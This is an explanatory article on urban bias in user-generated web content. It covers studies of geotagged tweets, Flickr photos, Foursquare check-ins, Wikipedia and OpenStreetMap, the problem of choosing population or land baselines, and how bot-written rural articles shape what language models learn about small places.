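# Urban bias in user-generated web content and in language model training data

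## What does it mean to say that online content is biased towards cities?

Online content has an urban bias when more of what ordinary people put on the web comes from city dwellers, or describes cities, than a stated baseline would predict. Researchers have looked for this bias on social media, on services where people record the places they visit, in Wikipedia and on maps that volunteers draw. It matters beyond those sites because search engines, navigation apps and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) draw on the same material. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Cities have more people than villages, so more text about them is to be expected, and the size of the bias, sometimes even its direction, depends on what the amount of content is divided by.

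### The kinds of content

User-generated content is the broadest term, and it has no generally accepted definition, as Wunsch-Vincent and Vickery noted in *Participative Web* (2007), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They proposed three tests: the material has been published, at least to a group; making it took some creative effort; and it was made outside professional routines. A hiker's blog post about a trail passes all three, but an email about the trail fails the first and a newspaper report fails the third. Researchers on urban bias apply the creative-effort test loosely, since they also count records that show only that somebody visited a café.

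Geographers use Michael Goodchild's term "volunteered geographic information" for user-generated content that carries a location, such as a holiday photograph on the photo-sharing site Flickr with a geotag (coordinates attached to the file). In *Citizens as Voluntary Sensors*, Goodchild (2007) argued that government mapping had been in decline in most countries since the middle of the twentieth century, and that residents know place names, which satellites cannot see. He pictured the world's six billion people as a network of sensors who could fill the gap. These sensors are sparser in rural places, where fewer people live, which hints at why such places may be poorly covered. Content with a location is also only part of what people post. In *A Tale of Cities*, Hecht and Stephens (2014) put the share of tweets with coordinates at 1 to 3 per cent.

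A location-based social network lets users share which places they visit. Foursquare is the usual example in research. Users check in when they arrive at a place such as a bar or an airport, and the check-in records the user, the named venue and the time. Everything users contribute this way has a location, so all of this user-generated content on Foursquare is also volunteered geographic information.

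In peer production, many volunteers build one shared resource and can change each other's work. Wikipedia is the best-known example, and OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, applies the same approach to roads and buildings. Labels for online content overlap, and a footpath in OpenStreetMap fits three of them. People tweet when they feel like it, whereas volunteers on an encyclopedia or a map aim to cover everything. Some of these volunteers run automated programs, called bots, to fill in places that nobody has written about.

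### Who is writing, and about where

Suppose a woman from San Francisco spends five days in Yosemite National Park and posts geotagged tweets about her holiday. Hecht and Stephens use this example to show how counting tweets by their coordinates can mislead. The tweets have an urban author but are counted in the very rural counties around the park, so rural people appear to tweet a lot. The error can be very large. In San Juan County, Colorado, which has few residents and a scenic highway, Hecht and Stephens found 1.19 Flickr users per resident when they used raw geotags.

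Hecht and Stephens tried two rules for identifying where users live and reported results under both. The first treats a user as local to a county if the user posted there on occasions at least ten days apart. This favours heavy users and can make a frequent traveller a "local" of several counties. The second assigns all of a user's posts to the county where the user was most active, even if the user has moved to the city but keeps going back to the farm. Some tourists were still counted as locals, since nine of the ten counties with the most Flickr users per resident contained a national park or similar attraction.

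Wikipedia has the opposite problem. An article's coordinates show which place it describes, but its editors could be anywhere, and an IP address identifies an editor's country far more reliably than their county. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2016) therefore measured editors' attention instead of their residence. It counted an editor as locally focused on a county if at least 10 per cent of their work on geotagged articles concerned that county. This is a proxy for localness, the degree to which content about a place comes from people who live there or know it well, and an outsider who devoted enough of their edits to a county would also count. The measure does track a difference in content, however. When two coders read a sample of articles about very rural places, they found that locally focused editors had contributed much more on history and culture, while other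 editors had contributed more text of the kind a bot could assemble from census tables.

A place can be well covered online even when its residents post very little. The counties around Yosemite, for example, may have many photographs but very little content from people who live there all year. That content is useful to a visitor looking for viewpoints but useless to a researcher who wants to know what rural Californians think. The reverse also happens, when rural people post mostly about national politics or football and don't describe their own towns.

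### Where the city stops

Studies of the United States usually start from the Census Bureau's classification, which labels small blocks of land urban or rural by how densely people have built on them. Hecht and Stephens used the 2010 rules, as did Johnson and colleagues. Under those rules, a dense settlement counted as urban if it had at least 2,500 people. The studies then measure how urban a county is by the percentage of its residents who live in urban areas, which is 100% in San Francisco County and 0% in Bristol Bay Borough, Alaska.

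The U.S. Census Bureau has since raised its threshold for an urban area, unchanged since 1910, to 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units. The bureau's *Redefining Urban Areas following the 2020 Census* (2022) estimated that this change alone would reclassify about 1,000 areas, with 3.5 million inhabitants, from urban to rural. A study that uses the old threshold can therefore count a small town as urban while a study that uses the new one counts it as rural.

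For comparing groups of counties, researchers often turn to a six-class scheme from the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency for health data. Its 2023 version looks like this:

| Class | Which counties | Number of counties | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large central metro | The core of a metropolitan area of 1 million people or more | 67 | 30.8% |
| 2. Large fringe metro | The other counties of such an area | 368 | 25.5% |
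| 3. Medium metro | Metropolitan areas of 250,000 to 999,999 | 395 | 21.2% |
| 4. Small metro | Metropolitan areas of 50,000 to 249,999 | 356 | 8.8% |
| 5. Micropolitan | Areas around a town of 10,000 to 49,999 | 658 | 8.4% |
| 6. Noncore | All remaining counties | 1,300 | 5.4% |

The most quotable ratios in this literature compare class 1 with class 6, the two ends of the scale, and leave out nearly 64 per cent of Americans. Papers tend to call class 6 "entirely rural", which is a rough description, since these noncore counties can contain towns of several thousand people.

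The US Department of Agriculture's Rural-Urban Continuum Codes divide the countryside more finely. Codes 1 to 3 cover metropolitan counties, grouped by the size of their metropolitan area. Codes 4 to 9 cover the rest, grouped by urban population, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*: 4 and 5 are for counties with 20,000 or more urban residents, 6 and 7 for 5,000 to 20,000, and 8 and 9 for fewer than 5,000. Of these, the even-numbered codes are for counties that border a metropolitan area. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes* cautions that changes in the criteria have made the codes less comparable from one decade to the next.

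Researchers can also regroup the codes. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), a test of what language models know about US counties, labels codes 1 to 3 urban, 4 to 6 suburban and 7 to 9 rural, although the department classes codes 4 to 6 as nonmetropolitan. The commuter suburbs of Chicago or Atlanta are in code 1, so they count as urban, while a "suburban" county may be a farming county with one mid-sized town and no adjacent metropolis.

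The choice of definition greatly affects who counts as rural. Metropolitan areas are defined as labour markets, so an outlying county is included if at least a quarter of its workers commute to the centre, or if commuters from the centre hold at least a quarter of its jobs. Such counties contain plenty of farmland. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, 66.3 million Americans lived in areas the Census Bureau classed as rural in 2020, but only 46 million lived in nonmetropolitan counties. Of the census-rural residents, 56 per cent live in metropolitan counties. About 29 million people are rural under both definitions, and nearly 83 million under at least one. A study that classifies whole counties as urban or rural will therefore count many rural residents, and their posts, as urban.

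Definitions of "urban" vary even more between countries. In China, Johnson and colleagues had to rely on an official definition that follows administrative districts, so a Chinese "percentage urban" does not measure the same thing as an American one. Six international organisations developed the Degree of Urbanisation for such comparisons. It ignores administrative boundaries and divides the map into a grid of one-kilometre squares. A city is a cluster of adjoining squares with at least 1,500 people each and 50,000 in total. Towns and semi-dense areas need at least 300 people per square and 5,000 in total, and everywhere else is rural. By national definitions, 58 per cent of the world's population was urban in 2025, according to *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). On the grid, cities and towns together hold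 81 per cent. The difference is almost 1.9 billion people, many of them in South Asian and African settlements that are classed as towns on the grid but as villages in national statistics.

The grid depends on population estimates whose accuracy is disputed. Láng-Ritter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the global population grids badly undercount rural people. Their evidence was that the grids show almost nobody in valleys where people lived before dams flooded them. UN DESA replied that the grids by design place no one on land that is under water today. That seems a good answer to the evidence from dams, but it does not establish how accurate the grids are in the rest of the countryside. If a grid misses rural residents, measures of content per person will make rural places look better covered than they are.

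### What to divide by

Take two invented counties, one a city and one rural, and count the encyclopedia articles about each.

| | City county | Rural county | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | |
| Articles | 500 | 20 | City, 25 to 1 |
| Articles per 10,000 people | 5 | 20 | Rural, 4 to 1 |
| Good articles | 200 | 1 | City, 200 to 1 |
| Share of articles that are good | 40% | 5% | City, 8 to 1 |
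| Good articles per 10,000 people | 2 | 1 | City, 2 to 1 |

All these figures describe the same 520 articles. The lead changes twice because the number of good articles per person equals articles per person multiplied by the share of articles that are good. The city has a quarter of the rural county's articles per person but eight times its share of good ones, so it has twice as many good articles per person. A single volunteer could erase that lead by improving one more rural article, which would give the county two good articles for its 10,000 people.

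Real data show the same reversal. In the English Wikipedia's coverage of US counties, Johnson and colleagues found more articles per person in rural places but more good articles per person in urban ones. They pointed out that many earlier studies assumed fair coverage means equal content per person. By that standard, Wikipedia would look heavily biased towards the countryside, even though bots and passing editors had written much of the rural surplus. The assumption is doubtful anyway, because a river or a small town needs an article however few people live nearby, which leaves thinly populated areas with more to describe per resident.

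The share of coverage that counts as unbiased changes greatly if it is based on land area instead of population. According to the figures in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Defining rural areas*, nonmetropolitan counties hold 14 per cent of the US population and 72 per cent of its land. If 40 per cent of a website's articles were about those counties, they would be overrepresented relative to their population but underrepresented relative to their land area.

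Rural Americans are on average older and poorer than urban ones, so a raw gap between city and country mixes the effect of remoteness with the effects of age and income. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran their analysis both with and without statistical controls for income, age and other traits. The raw analysis describes what rural readers find, while the controlled one is better for working out why. It also separates the gap between urban and rural places from the gap between rich and poor ones. These are easy to confuse because some places are both rural and poor, but there are also prosperous rural counties and poor cities.

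The right baseline depends on the purpose. Somebody using tweets to gauge public opinion should measure the number of rural authors per rural resident. A traveller or ambulance dispatcher using a volunteer-made map needs to know whether a particular road is on it, and high average coverage doesn't help if that road is missing.

### Why web text matters to a language model

A language model first learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text. Developers take much of it from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In training, the model receives stretches of text and predicts each next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. What the model can later answer without a search comes largely from this process, so it has few chances to learn about a place with few pages.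 Ordinary training does not adjust for population, so from the two invented counties a model would get 500 articles about the city and 20 about the rural county, even though the rural county has more articles per person. Developers also filter web pages for quality before training, which can change the proportions again. Some local knowledge is also hard to collect. Gao and colleagues point out that much of what people know about their own county is in newsletters, small forums and municipal reports that search engines rarely index in full.

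## How far do cities dominate social media and check-in apps?

Hecht and Stephens found that the most urban counties in the United States had more content per resident than the most rural ones on every service they compared. The ratio was about two to one for Flickr photos, five to one for tweets and twenty to one for Foursquare check-ins. The data date from 2013 or earlier, and the size of the Foursquare gap depends heavily on who counts as a resident of a rural county.

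### Three services, county by county

Hecht and Stephens collected 56.7 million geotagged tweets posted by 1.6 million people over 25 days in August and September 2013. They also collected every reasonably precise geotagged Flickr photo of a place in the United States uploaded before November 2012, which gave them 52.0 million photos by about 522,000 people. Foursquare check-ins are private by default, so they used check-ins that appeared as tweets because people had linked their Foursquare accounts to Twitter. This gave them 11.1 million check-ins by about 122,000 people, but excluded everyone who kept their check-ins inside the app.

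They then credited each post to the county where its author seemed to live, using the ten-day and plurality rules described earlier. The ten-day rule leaves out anyone who posted only once, and the plurality rule picks the county where the user posted most. The table shows how many times higher each figure was in the core counties of large metropolitan areas (class 1 of the six-class scheme) than in noncore counties (class 6).

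| Measure | Plurality rule | Ten-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users per resident | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Lifetime tweets per resident | 5.3 | not calculated |
| Flickr photos per resident | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Median photos per Flickr user | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Foursquare users per resident | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Foursquare check-ins per resident | 23.1 | 18.4 |

Core urban counties had 3.5 times as many Twitter users per resident as rural counties. Dividing the Twitter ratio of 5.3 by 3.5 suggests that each urban user had posted about one and a half times as much as a rural user. Most of the gap therefore came from the number of people using Twitter with geotagging switched on. The lifetime totals also include tweets without coordinates, which is some evidence that the urban lead extends beyond geotagged posts, but it is weak because the sample includes only people who geotagged at least one tweet.

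These ratios use only the two ends of the scale. To include the counties in between, Hecht and Stephens calculated rank correlations between the urban share of a county's population and each measure of its content. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the counties in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, makes it harder to test whether such a correlation could be chance. Two adjoining counties in western Kansas probably have similar ages, incomes and phone coverage, so data from the second adds little to data from the first. An ordinary significance test still counts all of the some 3,100 counties as independent evidence. Hecht and Stephens used a correction that the statistician Peter Clifford and colleagues published in 1989. It estimates the equivalent number of independent counties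 from the resemblance between neighbours, then tests the correlation using that smaller number, without changing the correlation itself.

The correction can make a large difference. Among 3,100 independent counties, a correlation of 0.1 would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand tries. If the counties were equivalent to only 300 independent ones (an invented figure), it would arise by chance about one time in twelve, too often for most researchers to report it as a finding. Nearly all the correlations in the study passed the strictest conventional significance test before the correction, but several failed afterwards.

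The main results still held. The correlation with urban population was 0.61 to 0.63 for Foursquare check-ins per resident and around 0.5 for both Twitter users and tweets per resident, but only 0.20 to 0.26 for Flickr photos per resident. Activity also did not always decline steadily from city to countryside. In the outer counties of large metropolitan areas, which include many suburbs, the median Flickr user had 42 per cent more photos than the median user in the core.

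### Where the gap disappeared

Rural Twitter users were not clearly less connected than urban ones. The number of accounts a typical user followed was not significantly related to how urban the county was. Rural users had slightly more followers under the ten-day rule and slightly fewer under the plurality rule, though the second result was only marginally significant. This was surprising because Eric Gilbert and colleagues had found in 2007 that rural users of MySpace, an early social network, had less than half as many friends as urban users. Hecht and Stephens could not tell whether rural users had caught up or whether people use Twitter differently. They did find that urban users' tweets mentioned other users modestly more often, which is one way news spreads on the service.

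Flickr users per resident showed no significant urban lead under either rule, probably because both rules still counted tourists as locals around national parks such as Denali in Alaska and Arches in Utah. Under the plurality rule, people who take geotagged photos only on holiday are counted as living wherever they took the most. Under the ten-day rule, a tourist who returns to the same park two weeks later counts as a local. These errors add users to rural counties with few residents, so the true urban lead is probably larger than the measured one.

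### Why one Foursquare ratio is 24 and the other 9

Travellers probably explain the disagreement over Foursquare too. Hecht and Stephens suggested that the service's heaviest users check in wherever they go, including when they travel. A sales representative from Denver who checks in from the same rural county in March and again in April counts as a local there under the ten-day rule, but counts as a local only in Denver under the plurality rule.

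The ratios in the table fit this explanation. Under the plurality rule, users and check-ins have almost the same ratio, so rural users checked in about as often on average as urban ones. Under the ten-day rule, urban locals checked in about twice as often as rural locals (18.4 divided by 8.7). The people the ten-day rule adds to rural counties evidently checked in there only a few times, as one would expect of people passing through.

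The sample also had very few rural users. Core urban counties had about five times the population of noncore counties at the time, so having 24.4 times as many users per resident means roughly 120 core urban users for every noncore one. The whole sample had 122,000 users, so the 1,300 or so noncore counties can have had no more than about a thousand between them, which is less than one each. When the true number is so small, a modest number of misplaced travellers changes the ratio greatly. The ratio for check-ins changes much less between the two rules, from 23.1 to 18.4, so it is safer to quote.

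Even the lowest Foursquare ratio, 8.7, is well above any Twitter or Flickr ratio. Since everything users contribute to Foursquare has a location, Hecht and Stephens argued that the service as a whole had failed to appeal to rural people, perhaps because rural areas have few venues to check in to. They also argued that research on how people move around, much of which used Foursquare data, describes the movements of city people and may not hold for anyone else.

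### Posts by people passing through

Many studies treat a tweet sent from a county as the view of somebody who lives there, without checking where the user lives. *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media* (Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues, 2016) tested that assumption on four datasets: 51.2 million tweets from late 2014, 10.8 million from the summer of 2015, 15.4 million Flickr photos, and 7.8 million check-ins labelled as coming from Swarm, the app to which Foursquare moved its check-in feature in 2014. The Swarm label is misleading because these check-ins date from September 2010 to January 2011. They come from the same collection that Hecht and Stephens used, so they are not an independent sample.

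Besides the ten-day and plurality rules, the study used two other tests of whether an author was local. One takes the central point of all a user's posts as home if at least half of the posts lie within 30 kilometres of it. The other uses the place name in the user's profile. Applying the four tests to four datasets gave sixteen estimates of the share of geotagged posts that came from locals, with a median of 75 per cent.

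The individual results ranged from 1 to 91 per cent, so the 75 per cent figure is a rough guide at best. The 1 per cent result came from applying the profile test to Swarm, where it could find a home county for only 16 per cent of users. The tests also often gave different home counties for the same person. Even in the dataset where their results matched most, all four gave the same county for only 16 per cent of the users they could all place. Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues therefore advised researchers to run more than one test and check whether their findings hold.

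Locals wrote a smaller share of the posts from rural counties than from urban ones. In the 2014 data, they wrote 82 per cent of the tweets from counties where more than 90 per cent of residents lived in urban areas, and 63 per cent from counties where fewer than 10 per cent did. Outsiders' share was therefore about twice as high in the very rural counties.

Those two percentages depend on the ten-day rule, which could place only 60 per cent of the Twitter users. The rule would exclude a farmer who tweets twice a year but include a frequent traveller, so it may exaggerate the share of outsiders in places where residents post little. But the other tests showed a similar rural pattern, except for the profile test on Swarm, and the pattern remained after the study controlled for age, income, ethnicity and occupation. The urban share of the population had a stronger association with localness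 than any of these traits in all four datasets, while household income had almost none. At least on this measure, the disadvantage of rural counties is separate from that of poor ones.

This effect matters for studies that count posts by their coordinates. Multiplying it by the ratios from Hecht and Stephens would be a mistake, because they had already assigned visitors' posts to the visitors' home counties.

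Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis that ranked American places by how happy the words in their tweets were, but counted only tweets by locals. State rankings changed little, although Nevada, which has many tourists, fell from 15th to 25th. Some counties moved much further. St. Louis County, Missouri, fell from 162nd to 657th. The tweets came from the period after a police officer shot Michael Brown there, and visitors' cheerful posts had hidden the residents' mood. Iroquois County, Illinois, a rural county on a major interstate highway, rose 190 places, probably because drivers passing through had tweeted less happily than residents.

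The ranking covered only counties with at least 3,000 tweets. Its published figures imply that about 1,260 qualified, so about three-fifths of the counties in the contiguous United States had too few tweets for a reliable score, even in a collection of nearly 62 million.

### Newer evidence, in the United States and elsewhere

Both studies describe one country between about 2010 and 2015 and include only the small minority of people who chose to geotag or share their posts. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), a study of New Zealand, cites a sample of 113 million tweets, of which only 0.85 per cent had geotags, and notes that the feature is off by default. People who switch it on also differ from other users in age, social class and language. If rural users are more reluctant than urban ones to reveal where they are, the ratios for geotagged tweets overstate the gap for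 tweets in general.

Later work has mostly accepted the imbalance without measuring it again. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) used 2.6 billion posts to compare life satisfaction and happiness across US counties. It warns that Twitter users are disproportionately young, urban and politically engaged, but the evidence it cites for this dates from 2019 or earlier. The analysis gives less weight to counties with noisy estimates, which tend to have small populations (the correlation between a county's weight and its population, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.70). This keeps a few unusual tweets from distorting the national pattern, but it also reduces the influence of rural people who posted and can't add the views of those who never did.

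*Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) divided Japan into grid squares and found posts heavily concentrated in a few of them, in the centres of large cities such as Tokyo and Osaka. The map of posts closely resembled the maps of where people live and where they work. Much of the concentration may therefore reflect where Japanese people live, and the comparison doesn't establish an urban lead per person like the one in the United States. The choice of baseline also matters, because a business district full of commuters will have a great many posts per resident even if nobody in it posts unusually often.

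A reported breakdown of Foursquare's users is weak evidence against the large American ratios. *Temporal visitation patterns of points of interest in cities* (2023) repeats the breakdown, which is 64 per cent urban and 36 per cent from towns and rural communities, and concludes that the difference is "not that high". But the breakdown groups towns with rural communities and doesn't give each group's share of the general population. Only about a fifth of Americans lived in rural areas by the 2010 census definition, so if the 36 per cent referred to the same group in the United States, rural people would have been heavily overrepresented. More likely, many of these "towns" would count as urban in the census. The study's own 90 million check-ins, from 2012 to 2014, are grouped by city, so they can't show whether urban users were overrepresented.

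*One country, multiple portraits* (2026), the most recent measurement, examined phone locations rather than posts. It tested how well two sources, one from Facebook and one pooled from several apps, represented the population of each municipality in a country. It measured spatial autocorrelation in the coverage errors with Moran's I, which is near 0 when high and low values are scattered at random and approaches 1 when neighbours are very alike. Moran's I was 0.28 for Facebook and 0.62 for the pooled apps, and the errors clustered in different parts of the country. A correction that works for one source may therefore fail for another. Whole regions can also be missing at once, so researchers can't safely fill in a poorly covered municipality from its neighbours.

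### What has become of the data

Repeating the Twitter count would now be very expensive. In 2023 Twitter, now X, cut the number of tweets anyone could collect for free from 500,000 a month to 1,500. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) gives the price of the largest standard package as $5,000 a month for a million tweets. At that rate, collecting a sample as large as the one Hecht and Stephens downloaded in 25 days would take nearly five years and cost about $280,000. Larger packages were available at negotiated prices.

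Researchers have been turning to other sources. Smith and colleagues reviewed 1,409 papers that used social media to study cities and found that Twitter's share had been falling since 2022, although they could not tell how much of the fall was due to the new prices. Over the whole period, 36 per cent of the papers used Twitter and 15.5 per cent used Weibo, a similar Chinese service. A 2018 review of geographic research put Weibo's share at only 2.9 per cent. The research is becoming less American, but the papers Smith and colleagues reviewed are about urban life, so the growth of Weibo studies is not in itself evidence about the Chinese countryside.

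Because so few posts are geotagged, researchers often infer where users live. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, inferred locations for about 80 per cent of its X users, 34 per cent from profile text, 14 per cent from the content of posts and 32 per cent from the locations of friends. It reports these results for five places, all of them cities, ranging from San Francisco to South Bend, Indiana. The cost of access limited its X data to a single year.

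Foursquare has changed even more. It closed City Guide, its app for finding and reviewing places, in December 2024 and the web version in April 2025, but kept Swarm running (Foursquare, *City Guide Sunset*). In September 2026, Flynn (2026) reported in *Infillion acquires location data company Foursquare* that Infillion, an advertising technology company, was buying the whole business, including a database of 16 billion check-ins. Infillion said it would evaluate Swarm's future and might make it open source or find a partner for it. Users could in principle download their own histories and donate them to researchers, but Reece (2026), a developer who still uses Swarm, wrote in October that its export "barely works".

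The list of venues is easier to get than the check-ins. Willison's *Foursquare Open Source Places* reported in November 2024 that Foursquare had released details of more than 100 million places, with monthly updates, under a licence that permits commercial use. Foursquare has since tightened access. Its *Evolving FSQ Open Source Places* says that releases from October 2025 onwards are available only through three supported channels, while older ones stay in a public archive. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, Foursquare requires users to give contact information first. Other services still use the data, including Eurosky, which combines it with OpenStreetMap and another open map dataset in a free place-lookup service covering about 112 million places. A researcher could use such a list to count the cafés recorded per resident in a rural county, but would need the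 check-ins to find out whether anyone there uses the app.

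## Are rural places missing from Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, or badly described?

In the United States, rural places are mostly present but badly described. Volunteers on Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap try to cover every town and road, so cities don't have the large lead in quantity there that they had on Twitter and Foursquare. Rural counties have more articles and map features per resident than cities do. However, a larger share of the rural material comes from bots and bulk imports, and editors who focus on the area wrote very little of it. In China, where the law blocked bulk imports to OpenStreetMap, much of the rural map was missing.

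The main evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who compared Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap across the 3,109 counties of the contiguous United States and 344 Chinese prefectures. They used 218,709 articles about American places from the English Wikipedia and 46,124 about Chinese places from the Chinese Wikipedia. The OpenStreetMap data date from February 2014 for the United States and July 2015 for China. They left out articles about anything larger than a county or prefecture, such as a state, because its coordinates would have assigned the whole article to a single county or prefecture.

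### What counts as a good description

Volunteers rate most articles in the English Wikipedia on a seven-step scale from "stub" to "featured article". Under Wikipedia's guidelines, C-class is the lowest rating for articles that are still useful to a casual reader. Johnson and colleagues used the share of a county's articles rated C-class or better as their broadest measure of quality. They applied it only to the United States because they knew of no research validating the Chinese edition's ratings.

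They also measured how varied the links in a county's articles were, using a formula from information theory called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the links that lead to article i. Suppose a county's articles contain eight links. If all eight lead to the article on the US census, the entropy is 0. If four lead there and the other four lead to four different articles, it is 2. If all eight lead to different articles, it is 3. A low value suggests boilerplate. The measure favours counties with many articles, since a longer list of links can reach a higher value.

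On OpenStreetMap, the equivalent measure was the number of tags per feature. Tags are labels that record what a feature is, along with details such as opening hours. Without them, a program reading the map can't distinguish a hospital from a bar.

Johnson and colleagues determined who had written an article by tracing each word of the current version back to the editor who added it. Counting edits would have given a corrected typo the same weight as a new section. They identified bots mainly by username and grouped bot edits with those made using two popular tools for editing many articles in a batch. They counted a map feature as machine-made if its latest edit belonged to a set of more than 1,000 changes that arrived faster than one per second. An imported road counted as human work if a volunteer later moved it slightly, so the map figures understate how much came from imports.

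### More per person, but worse

The table shows how strongly each measure rises or falls with the urban share of the population. A value of 0.3 means that a county one standard deviation more urban (about 31 percentage points in the United States) scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on that measure. Negative values mean that more rural counties score higher, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

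| Measure | US | US, with controls | China | China, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per person | −0.51 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Map points per person | −0.50 | −0.41 | 0.07 (n.s.) | −0.12 |
| Map lines and shapes per person | −0.51 | −0.41 | 0.28 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Share of articles at C-class or better | 0.31 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Such articles per person | 0.13 | 0.12 | – | – |
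| Variety of links | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Human share of article text | 0.31 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Human-written text per person | −0.42 | −0.37 | – | – |
| Locally focused editors' share of text | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Their text per person | 0.11 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Tags per map feature | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Human share of map points | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.13 (n.s.) |
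| Human share of map lines and shapes | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.10 (n.s.) |

In the United States, rural counties had more content per person, but urban counties scored higher on nearly every measure of quality. An increase of one standard deviation in urban population was associated with a 48 per cent higher share of articles rated C-class or better, or 41 per cent higher with the controls. These are relative increases, so a 48 per cent increase would raise a share of 10 per cent to nearly 15 per cent.

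In the United States, bots did not account for the whole rural surplus, because rural counties also had more human-written text per person than urban ones. But they had less text per person by editors who focused on the county. In the most rural counties (class 6 of the six-class scheme), these editors had written about 4 per cent of the text, compared with 37.6 per cent in the core counties of large metropolitan areas. Bots and batch tools had written a median of 23.4 per cent in the most rural counties and 4.5 per cent in the core urban ones. In many rural counties, their share was over 60 per cent.

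The 10 per cent threshold for counting an editor as locally focused may explain part of the gap. Someone who has edited thousands of articles about places could easily devote a tenth of that effort to Los Angeles County, but would struggle to do so for a county with only twenty articles. Some editors who know a rural county well will therefore not count as locally focused there.

Locally focused editors and passing editors also contributed different kinds of text. In the 25 very rural articles the study's two coders examined, rich local information made up 61.3 per cent of the text by locally focused editors and 24.0 per cent of the text by passing ones. Bot-like material made up 16 per cent and 39 per cent, respectively. Only five of the articles were read by both coders, whose agreement on them was reasonable (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample is small, but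 the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Even so, passing editors probably supply most of the local detail in rural articles. If locally focused editors write 4 per cent of the text and bots write about 23 per cent, passing editors write the remaining 73 per cent. A quarter of that is about 18 per cent of all the text, while three-fifths of the locally focused editors' share is only about 2 per cent. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that rural coverage relies heavily on outsiders who take an interest.

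Income does not fully explain the gap between urban and rural counties in the United States. With the other traits held constant, household income had no association with the share of Wikipedia articles rated C-class or better. Counties with more white-collar workers had better articles, and because these workers tend to earn more, that association may include some of the effect of income. Income had a clearer association with OpenStreetMap, where richer counties had a larger share of features added by hand.

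### China without bulk imports

American volunteers filled in much of the rural map by importing government data, including TIGER, the Census Bureau's national street file. Chinese law keeps geographic data above a certain level of detail secret, so volunteers could not use the import tools there. In July 2015, OpenStreetMap had 22.6 million points in China. More than a year earlier, it already had 494 million in the contiguous United States, although China has over four times as many people.

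Rural China also lacked the surplus of map features found in rural America. China's urban prefectures had more lines, shapes and tags per person than its rural ones. Johnson and colleagues concluded that without bots and bulk imports, rural content is often missing and is worse where it exists.

China is an imperfect test of that conclusion, because the law also hinders people who map by hand. *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* reports that volunteers had mapped few buildings even in Chinese cities, and attributes this to the legislation. More recently, *OSM+* (2025) described road coverage in China as still relatively incomplete. Some map features must also have been uploaded in bulk, since the share that people had added by hand varied between prefectures.

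The Chinese results also change once the analysis controls for the sex ratio, ethnicity, age and education. All four urban leads in quality lose statistical significance, and so do the leads in map lines and tags per person. The lead in the variety of links falls to zero, while prefectures with more college graduates still have much more varied links. Rural China did have poorer content, but lower education may explain this better than remoteness does. The Chinese analysis did not control for income, so education may partly stand in for wealth. With only 344 prefectures, a modest effect of remoteness would also be harder to detect than in the United States. That may be why the lead in tags per feature lost significance even though it only halved.

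### Thousands of articles from one template

Much of the rural surplus in the English Wikipedia dates from October 2002, when Derek Ramsey started a bot that added many articles about American towns. All of them used the same text template, according to *Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins* (2014). By 2005, bots had written 36,000 articles about places. One researcher excluded the English edition from a statistical comparison because of these articles, as Johnson and Lescak noted in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022).

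A bot can use census tables to write that Robinson, North Dakota, had 36 residents in 2020 and covers 0.17 square miles. The tables contain nothing about the bar in Robinson that registered a trademark on the phrase "Geographical Center of North America" in 2016, although Rugby, another town in the state, had already claimed the title. Unless a person added details like that, the article on Robinson would differ from thousands of others only in its names and numbers.

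This is a particular problem for software. In 2016 many programs represented a place by the links in its article, which made it hard to tell apart two towns whose articles both link mainly to the census, the county and the state. Johnson and colleagues wrote that rural areas often "look the same" to such programs. A language model has a similar difficulty. The template's sentences appear tens of thousands of times in its training data, so it learns to continue them fluently, but the population of any one town may appear only a few times. The model can therefore learn how articles about small towns are worded without learning much about each town.

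The most extreme case is the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. It has just over 6 million articles, more than any edition except English. Most come from Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson. The bot wrote about 4 million articles on geography alone, according to *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025). It searched GeoNames, a global database of place names, for places that had no article yet. It then took each place's name, type and coordinates, worked out the climate from NASA data, and put the results into ready-made sentences.

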